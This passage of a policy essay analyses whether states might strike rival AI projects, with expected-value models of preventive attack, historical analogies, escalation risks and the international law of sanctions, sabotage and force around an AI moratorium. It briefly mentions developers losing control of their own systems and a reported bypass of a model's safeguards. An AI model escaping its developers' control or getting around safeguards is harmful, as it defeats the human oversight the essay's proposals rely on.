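But suppose that after the first year one country will have advanced AI, and the other's chance of winning a war will drop to 10%. The weaker country could then expect only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so the stronger one would not have to leave it more than 10 for the last two years. Even if the weaker country got all 100 units in the first year, it would get only 110 from peace, less than the 140 it expects from attacking immediately.

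The rising country would like to promise an equal split, because 150 is better than 140 for it too, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Some German generals reasoned this way in 1914, when they expected Russia's enlarged army and new railways to be ready by about 1917. Historians disagree about how much this reasoning contributed to the war.

Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, in attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. AI chips also affect future bargaining power, because a country that gives them up this year has less to bargain with next year.

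### When an attack looks worthwhile

Let q be the chance that a rival succeeds in building a decisive AI system, and L the loss if it does. A government that does nothing expects to lose q × L. A strike prevents the rival's success with probability s and costs C, including whatever the rival does in return, so after a strike the expected loss is q × (1 − s) × L + C. Attacking looks worthwhile when

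q × s × L > C.

Take q = 30%, s = 50%, L = 1,000 and C = 100. The strike avoids an average loss of 150 and costs 100, so it looks worthwhile, even though the rival would probably have failed anyway and the strike is no better than a coin toss. Other estimates of q and s give very different answers, and a strike that costs 100 makes sense in five of the nine cases here:

| Average loss avoided, with L = 1,000 | s = 20% | s = 50% | s = 80% |
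|---|---|---|---|
| q = 10% | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| q = 30% | 60 | 150 | 240 |
| q = 60% | 120 | 300 | 480 |

A government that doesn't know which case it faces can't safely average q and s separately. Suppose the rival is equally likely to have a serious project spread over many sites (q = 50%, s = 20%) or a weak one at a single site (q = 10%, s = 80%). The averages are again 30% and 50%, which suggests that a strike avoids a loss of 150. But the strike avoids a loss of 100 in the first case and 80 in the second, so the true average is 90 and the attack isn't worthwhile. Serious projects are probably harder to hit, so averaging q and s separately would make attacks look better than they are.

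Doubt about q is also a reason to wait. In the original example, striking now brings a net gain of 50. Suppose that in six months spies will know for certain whether the rival will succeed. The government would then strike only in the 30% of cases where the rival was going to succeed. If the strike still had a 50% chance of working, waiting would bring an average gain of 0.3 × (500 − 100) = 120. If the rival had meanwhile moved its chips underground and s had fallen to 20%, waiting would bring only 30. The government should therefore wait unless it expects s to fall below about 27%. So poor intelligence is most dangerous when leaders also think they are about to lose the ability to strike.

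Against a nuclear power, C depends mostly on the chance of nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 2,000 and the strike's other losses would total 50. A strike that avoids a loss of 150 is then not worthwhile if its chance of causing nuclear war is above 5%. A leader who thinks foreign domination would be as bad as nuclear war would set L at 2,000 and accept a risk of up to 12.5%.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

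RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies similar reasoning to AGI. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, the costs of those measures, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to the terms in the condition above. The fourth helps explain why Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without going to war, since British leaders increasingly believed the two countries could coexist.

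The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will come quickly, and that the first country to get there will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can still hope to catch up.

Even so, the study concludes that the absolute probability of war is low. An earlier version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), reached the same conclusion after examining three scenarios. Both versions find that an attack is more likely when a country wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from getting one.

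Although a country without AGI has more to fear, a country that already has it knows that the technology works, so it has less doubt about whether a rival can build it too. It may also expect its new weapons to make an attack easier. If these reasons make it more willing to attack, the danger of war would continue after the race ends, and a government that stayed out of the race to keep the peace could still face an attack when it tried to catch up.

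In the passage that Clark quotes, the study says leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believe both that AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force can prevent this without a general war that ends just as badly. The second belief is harder for American and Chinese leaders to hold, because each side has hundreds of nuclear warheads that can reach the other's cities.

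The first belief doesn't seem widespread in Beijing yet. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. The paper also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

These judgements could change quickly. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but also gives them a reason to attack. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the speed of the race is more dangerous.

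### From chip controls to an oil embargo

On the historical evidence, an open attack on a nuclear power is the measure most likely to lead to war. A total embargo looks like the next most dangerous, followed by covert cyberattacks and then limited export controls. Economic pressure therefore isn't always safer than sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so it includes both one of the less risky measures and the most dangerous one.

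China has been under American chip controls for four years. It has retaliated with controls on minerals and has turned away American chips, but it hasn't used force over them.

Japan, by contrast, responded to the oil embargo of 1941 by going to war. When Japan moved troops into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japanese assets, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile followed. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from America and could no longer pay for it. Its reserves would last two years at most, and less in a major war. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to leave China, where it had been fighting since 1937.

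Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan grew weaker with every day it waited. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and to cripple the American fleet first so that it couldn't interfere. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, less than five months after the freeze. Many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse.

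The oil embargo wasn't the only cause of the war, because Japan was already conquering its neighbours. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt meant to cut off all the oil or whether his officials applied the freeze on Japanese assets more strictly than he intended. If the officials did, a few of them made the most dangerous choice without a clear decision from the president.

Withholding chips is less likely to provoke a war than withholding oil. A navy burns its oil, but a data centre can use the same chips for years, and China also makes some of its own. Chip controls make China fall gradually further behind, but they don't set a date by which its armed forces can no longer operate. They would be more like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan if the United States also cut off energy or most trade, demanded that China abandon frontier AI, and offered no partial relief. A Chinese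 leader who believed that American superintelligence was a year away might feel the same pressure from much milder controls.

### Hacking, bombing and keeping quiet

*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, describes a survey experiment that varied the means of an attack on the United States while keeping its effects similar. Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even when they judged the damage to be comparable. Schneider had also found that players in US Naval War College games were reluctant to escalate after cyberattacks.

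Sabotage seems more likely to lead to war if it kills people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed news reports of imaginary attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Ruining a training run might therefore be less likely to start a war than cutting the power to a data centre that hospitals depend on.

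These experiments measured what citizens of democracies say, which is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do. The attacks they described also left the victim's place in the world unchanged. A government that believed it had lost its only chance to keep up might care more about that loss than about how the attack was carried out. The historical record is still fairly reassuring, since Iran answered Stuxnet and later sabotage with cyberattacks and more enrichment.

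A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes ranks the measures similarly. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs carry the most escalation risk. The report also recommends that Washington use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treats the report's ideas as advocacy of war, stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons, and warns that some of these ideas could become official policy. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that Washington is at least thinking about an attack, so even planning for one may add to the fear that leads to war.

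Secrecy can keep an attack from growing into a war, because the victim can pretend that nothing happened. When Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea in the early 1950s, the US government knew but kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007 but didn't admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and didn't retaliate. The more openly a government threatens or claims an attack, as it would have to under MAIM, the harder it is for the victim to ignore the attack.

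Open attacks on weaker states haven't always led to a long war. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. But a second war began eight months later, and in that one Iran hit data centres in countries that hadn't bombed it.

No nuclear power is known to have bombed another's weapons programme, so there is little experience to go on. Other attacks on nuclear powers have not led to the use of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped after four days, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers the following month.

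An attack on a nuclear power needn't start a nuclear war. India and Pakistan have attacked each other without starting one, but both could claim success and stop because neither was trying to make the other permanently weaker. If the United States destroyed China's largest data centres to keep it from superintelligence, China would have little reason to accept the result. It would also have to consider whether the United States would attack its nuclear forces next.

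### Why Taiwan is especially dangerous

China could slow American AI without attacking American territory, because most of TSMC's leading chip factories are in Taiwan. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the factories fairly quickly without any bombing. Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, so Beijing might act in the hope of avoiding a war with the United States and still end up in one.

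Some analysts think TSMC's factories protect Taiwan, because China depends on them too. Export controls weaken that protection. A Chinese government that can't buy TSMC's best chips loses less if production stops, and it may even gain if the United States had relied on those chips to stay ahead.

A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an AI project that was nearly finished, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. It would make more sense to a government that expected the race to last for years. But Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, and China still buys many ordinary chips there. Beijing also has reasons unrelated to AI for wanting Taiwan, so the AI race would probably add to the existing risk of war more than create a new one.

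TSMC's new factories in Arizona will slowly reduce what China could gain by stopping the ones in Taiwan. They may also reduce America's interest in defending the island.

### Does a moratorium make war more or less likely?

A verified moratorium would ease the commitment problem because a country without superintelligence doesn't have to promise not to use it. Its rivals can check what it is building instead of guessing what it will want later. In the earlier example, if inspections cut q from 30% to 5%, a strike would avoid an average loss of only 25 but cause the attacker a loss of 100.

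Under a moratorium, other governments also have to decide how to respond to breaches. After a confirmed breach, q might jump to 60%. If the breach was at a site that inspectors had already mapped, s might be 80%, and the strike would avoid 480. A moratorium could therefore make most years much safer and a few much more dangerous.

Iraq shows that a dispute over compliance with a ban can end in war. After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In November 2002 it declared Iraq in breach of its obligations and sent inspectors back. They found no stockpiles and wanted more time, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. Searches after the invasion found no active programmes and only old chemical munitions. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a government that can't tell whether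 a rival is arming may attack one that isn't. The ban gave the Bush administration a public case for war, although many of its members had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein anyway.

Breaches of arms treaties by nuclear powers have not led to war. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and left the treaty in 2019. No one seriously proposed bombing the Russian missiles, and no one attacked the Soviet Union over its biological weapons. A breach of an AI ban by the United States or China would probably end the ban before it led to war, and the race would then restart with less trust than before. Smaller states would be at greater risk of attack, especially under MIRI's draft, which allows strikes on countries that never joined.

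A moratorium can make war less likely even if it doesn't prevent every crisis. Suppose an AI race carries a 2% chance of war each year, and one in four serious breaches of a moratorium leads to war. If years without a breach are peaceful, the moratorium is safer as long as serious breaches happen in fewer than 8% of years. Nobody knows the real figures, but the treaty's designers can influence them. Slow, graduated penalties would lower the chance that a breach leads to war, and a long breakout time would give governments time to use them.

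By Powell's reasoning, a country that dismantled its chips first during the transition would be weaker in every later negotiation, so matched reductions in small steps would be safer than one large exchange. The way campaigners argue for a ban could also raise the risk of war. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone has less reason to build it but more reason to bomb anyone else who tries.

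### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

Two proposals from RAND researchers are meant to keep the peace without threatening a rival's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when nuclear planners wanted forces that could absorb an attack and still respond. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

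In the attack condition, better-protected American data centres lower s for China. If s fell from 50% to 30% in the earlier example, a strike would avoid an expected loss of only 90, so it would no longer be worth losing 100 to carry it out. Defences against AI-enabled weapons lower L for the United States, so it has less reason to attack a Chinese project. But AGI Rideout does little to reduce what China would lose if America got superintelligence first, and American defences against Chinese weapons might even increase that loss.

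The construction period could also be dangerous. If China saw that American data centres would be beyond its reach in two years, it might attack while it still could. RAND's preventive-attack study, as quoted by Clark, also recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. These protections would be least provocative if developers included them from the start, well before anyone thought AGI was close.

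Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would make its own promise official doctrine. It would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that China didn't expect to be subjugated. It would gather better intelligence on foreign AI, including signs of misuse or loss of control, and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The largest part of the plan is preparing society for attacks and accidents, with stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure, and practice at operating when systems fail.

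Mazarr still wants the United States to deter attacks by keeping the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. But the United States would be threatening to respond to an attack rather than to an advance in AI, which gives a nervous government much less reason to strike first.

The promises are the weak part of Mazarr's plan, as he partly admits when he says there is too little trust for them to work alone. A promise not to use superintelligence against China is the kind that Fearon argues a rising country can't make believable. The plan also asks the United States to keep up its AI investment, and China may give the spending more weight than the promise. If Mazarr is wrong to expect superintelligence to arrive gradually, the restraint he proposes would be hardest to maintain when it mattered most. Because both RAND proposals let AI development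 continue, neither would prevent a developer from losing control of its own system.

The promise not to attack has a small precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to strike each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, through several crises and some fighting. The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres in the same way. Each would have to decide whether to include its secret sites. A complete list would give the other country much of the information an inspector under a moratorium would want.

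## Who has the right to enforce a ban by pressure or force?

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites because both agreed to. Consent would also make inspections under a moratorium lawful, while sanctions, sabotage and strikes need some other legal basis. Most of the world may still regard a lawful measure as unfair.

### What a treaty can authorise

A government that signs a moratorium clearly has the right to admit foreign inspectors and accept limits on its own companies. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and it is void if one side obtained it through an illegal threat of force. The second rule is a problem for anyone who hopes that MAIM will lead to an agreement, because a government that let inspectors in after a rival threatened to bomb its data centres could later claim that it had never validly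 agreed.

States can arguably consent to force in advance. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft work similarly against members. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A company that trained a translation model with twice the permitted computing power could therefore, in principle, expose its country to a strike.

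The draft treaty can't create such consent for a state that never joined. Members of the treaty would need another legal basis for attacking that state, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties override its duties under other treaties.

### Sanctions

If the UN Security Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order every UN member to impose sanctions, as it did against Iran in 2006. The Council decides for itself what counts as a threat, so it could probably treat a superintelligence project as one. Governments may still dispute the sanctions, as Russia and China did when they refused to recognise the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025.

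A state can usually stop trading with another without anyone's permission. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the American embargo on Nicaragua didn't breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did breach a treaty between the two countries. American chip controls are therefore lawful unless they violate a trade agreement. China complained about them to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States answers that no trade panel may review its judgement about its own security. The organisation's appeals body hasn't had enough judges to function since 2019.

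Penalties on foreign companies that trade with the target are more contested, because one country is regulating business between two others. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with some American sanctions on Iran, but most of those operating in Iran left anyway.

### Sabotage and the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual* (2013) is the best-known attempt to apply existing law to cyberattacks. About 20 specialists wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and it isn't official NATO policy. They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it physically damaged centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that entitles a victim to fight back in self-defence.

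Much of the sabotage envisaged under MAIM, such as corrupting a training run or deleting saved copies of a model, would do no physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts who defined an attack in wartime counted a loss of function as damage only if the owner had to replace physical parts. By that standard, burning out a few power supplies would be an attack, but wiping out a year's work on a model might not be.

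Sabotage can be illegal without being a use of force. International law forbids states to coerce one another over matters each may decide for itself. How much computing a state puts into an AI model is such a matter until the state accepts a treaty limiting it. France also considers hacking into its computer systems a violation of its sovereignty, whereas Britain has said that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. Spying, the lowest step on the escalation ladder, isn't illegal in itself.

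A moratorium treaty would give states more legal ways to respond to a large training run. A state injured by a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, if they are proportionate, don't involve force and aim to make the other side comply. Rivals have no grounds for countermeasures without a treaty, because a country that trains an enormous model violates no obligation to them. If a treaty banned the run, a cyber operation that paused it without damaging anything might be lawful.

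### When may a state strike first?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres might therefore break the law even without attacking.

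Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it has been struck. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A UN panel restated the rule in 2004. It accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

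Some lawyers, including most of the Tallinn group, use a looser test that would let a state act in its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is still some way off. That is closer to MAIM's logic, since a state may have no defence once superintelligence exists. But the Tallinn group's version also requires the enemy to have committed itself to an armed attack. A rival that trains a model in the hope of dominating the world has not launched an armed attack or decided to launch one.

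The argument from self-defence is weaker still if the danger is that developers lose control of their system, because then nobody intends an attack. A state might plead necessity instead. In 1967 the British air force bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker wrecked outside British waters, to burn off its oil, and no government protested. But under the standard statement of the rule, by the UN's International Law Commission, necessity can't excuse a breach of the most basic prohibitions, and the commission counts the prohibition of aggression as one of these.

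Governments have sometimes condemned breaches of these rules without punishing them. Twelve days after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for it after making sure that it contained no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation. The resolution also recognised the right of all states, especially developing ones, to pursue peaceful technological and nuclear programmes, and a government whose data centre had been bombed would surely cite that passage.

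The strikes on Iran in June 2025 reopened the argument. Israel said it was facing its last chance to stop an existential threat, and the United States told the UN Security Council it had acted in collective self-defence. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic concluded that Israel's attack was illegal because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. The head of the IAEA said that month that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The best argument for the attack's legality may be that Israel and Iran were already at war, since they had exchanged missile attacks in 2024, a possibility raised by the Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany. If they are right, Israel didn't need a new imminent threat to justify its attack, though its response still had to be necessary and proportionate.

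Imminence was harder to claim in February 2026, because America's own intelligence director told Congress that Iran hadn't tried to rebuild its enrichment programme. Defenders of the second war can again say that it continued an existing conflict. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would follow neither a recent exchange of fire nor a history of open threats, so it would be harder to defend than either war with Iran.

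### The veto

A strike authorised by the Security Council would be lawful even without an imminent attack. But any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each veto sanctions or force against their own AI programmes and those of friendly states.

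International courts can't force a country to comply. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to obey the judgment. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, can only recommend action. Russia continued its war in Ukraine after 141 members voted to deplore the invasion in March 2022.

A moratorium that relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement would in practice bind every state except the five permanent members and the states they protected, because any of the five could veto action. The snapback provision in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal allowed UN sanctions to be restored without being blocked by a veto, but only because the Council had agreed to it beforehand.

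### Data centres as targets in war

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, regardless of who started it. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a building is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts much of this definition, and reads it more broadly to include some economic targets that sustain a war.

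A data centre that helps an army choose its targets would probably be a lawful target itself. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed something like this about Amazon's site in Bahrain. If they were right, the site could have been lawfully attacked even though it also served banks. The attacker would still have to take precautions, and would have to call off the strike if it expected the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain. That harm could include hospitals losing their records.

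A laboratory that trains a commercial chatbot is a civilian object. Firm evidence of a planned military use might change that, but the possibility that someone will one day use a later version of the chatbot in a weapon does not. Scher and colleagues mention that negotiators could choose to treat AI data centres as military facilities, but they leave this out of their own draft. They also don't require large clusters to be far from cities, partly because they think a data centre can usually be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

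### Would other countries accept rule by two?

MIRI's draft sets the same training limits for every member, but it gives the United States and China powers that no other country has. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a week, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either could refuse. The university would also have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and training data.

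Scher and colleagues say that the draft reflects where power over AI already lies and that a small council can act faster. They would let the council add countries with particular leverage over AI development, which might include the Netherlands because it makes lithography machines. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably get no seat. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

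The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced similar complaints for decades. The five members allowed to keep nuclear weapons promised in return to negotiate towards disarmament. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
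|---|---|---|
| Who may have the restricted technology | Five members may keep nuclear weapons | Nobody may build superintelligence |
| Who oversees inspections | The IAEA's board of 35 countries, none with a veto | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What non-members lose | Much of the trade in nuclear goods | The chips and equipment that could lead to superintelligence |

MIRI's draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty on the most important point, because the leading powers give up the same thing as everyone else. But American companies could keep selling models far above the new limits, while a country that had started late could never train one of its own. To that country, a ban would look like a way to make the current ranking permanent. The draft promises members access to permitted AI, and much would depend on how cheap and reliable that access was.

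Middle powers have mostly asked for measures other than a ban. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI, and Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, backed a declaration that AI should stay under human control. These countries want to work through the UN while considering whether the world needs a new AI institution. None of these proposals would by itself halt frontier training.

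The UN has the advantage of legitimacy in the developing world because nearly every country belongs to it. But the US objected to global rules before Trump's speech at the UN. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that an American official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council in September 2025.

Other designs would spread the power differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when the risks were unacceptable. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, combines nuclear-style institutions with an American-led allied partnership that would leave agreements with adversaries to its last phase. "Chips for Peace", a proposal on Lawfare, would also have the United States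 and its allies write the rules, but would commit them to share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out. Sharing would answer part of the fairness complaint, but China would probably see an allied club as a continuation of the chip controls, and its participation matters more to a ban than that of any other country outside the club.

Independent auditing might make any of these designs easier to accept, because a third country could trust the findings without trusting Washington or Beijing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. In the first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026), they argue that mutual restraint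 is the rational choice for each state. If that is right, an auditor's report might be most of what enforcement requires, because each government would mainly need reassurance about the other. But if either government would rather win the race, someone still has to act on the report.

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from AI company leaders call for urgent international legal work.

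### Lessons from the International Criminal Court

Most arms treaties regulate governments, but a moratorium would have to control companies and individual researchers. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a 2025 article on the law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce therefore recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), the leading international body that enforces obligations on individuals.

Complementarity is the ICC principle that transfers most easily to a moratorium. The court takes a case only when the state concerned is unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely. Under a moratorium, each country would likewise prosecute its own companies, and an international body would intervene only if that country protected them. Pearce also points to the court's detailed rules on cooperation between states, because a forbidden project might have its company in one country, its engineers in a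 second and its chips in a third. Pearce particularly wants to stop companies from developing AI illegally where the rules are lax and profiting from it elsewhere. Governments could help prevent this without a court by keeping the resulting products out of their markets.

Pearce doesn't expect states to put AI development under an international criminal court. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, for crimes such as genocide, which seem far worse than training too large a model. Scher and colleagues, however, suggest in a footnote that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

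The International Criminal Court's political history is discouraging. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Until 2022 every suspect it had publicly charged was African, which led many African governments to accuse it of bias. Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 and ignored its duty to arrest him. An AI body that punished only companies in small states would soon be accused of the same bias. Complementarity, the principle of deferring to genuine national investigations, wouldn't help much against a superpower that held a token investigation and declared the matter closed.

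### Research, speech and surveillance

The research ban in MIRI's draft also forbids members to teach or publish prohibited research, fund or supervise it, or provide tools for it. The ban covers research on more efficient AI chips and better training methods, but exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers and track their employment, including that of people in neighbouring fields who had broken no rule.

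In the United States, the research ban is probably the part of a moratorium most vulnerable to legal challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights (its trained parameters). They also consider classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts very rarely allow.

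The one close precedent is a 1979 case in which a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information, so no higher court decided whether such secrecy is constitutional. An American court might therefore strike down the research ban while China enforced it or claimed to.

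Inspections raise fewer constitutional problems. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it required officials to get a warrant if an owner refused to let inspectors in. It also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law would protect American secrets but give Beijing good reason to doubt the arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could move chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, provided it paid the owners.

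Whoever enforces a ban also gains power over companies that keep the rules. The order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 partly illustrates this. It required the company to cut off foreign nationals after a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so everyone lost access for 18 days. It remained unclear how good the evidence was and how anyone could have reviewed it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants the government to have options short of a shutdown.

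*What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the United States already requires permission to release a frontier model, and that nobody, including the government, knows what a company must do to get it. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over such a fundamental technology. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes control over AI policy in the United States moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. A strict ban would give those agencies more to do, and its rules would be easy to use against a company the president disliked.

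Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and shared international control. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doesn't would see the surveillance as a certain harm, accepted to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

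### Does extreme risk justify exceptional measures?

Defenders of a ban also argue that the danger changes what is permissible. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and note that societies take strict precautions against far smaller dangers, as in the nuclear industry. Everyone on Earth would bear the risk, though hardly anyone has agreed to it. If a factory had a 10% chance of killing everyone in town, few people would object to the police entering it without the owner's consent.

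The comparison depends on the 10% figure, which experts don't agree on. Pearce writes that a majority of surveyed experts put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that AI surpasses humans at every task. These figures are also opinions about something that has never happened, whereas nuclear regulators can at least test a reactor's parts. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the real dangers will probably look more like familiar ones and require less sweeping measures. Its two writers are critics of environmental alarmism who say they have no special knowledge of AI.

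People who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. On 30 November he asked for a slowdown but called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He thinks authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and that developers can build AI safely. A pause would also hurt the company he runs. Representative Casar responded the same day with another call for a ban.

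A rough calculation shows how much the justification for force depends on the estimate. Suppose that bombing a rival's data centres has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity. The average loss is 5% × 25% = 1.25% of everyone alive, so the attack has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If it removes a fifth of the danger, a leader who puts the risk at 10% sees a gain of 2 points and may feel obliged to attack. One who puts it at 1% sees a gain of 0.2 points and regards the attack as a terrible crime. (Someone who also counts future generations would accept a greater danger of war.)

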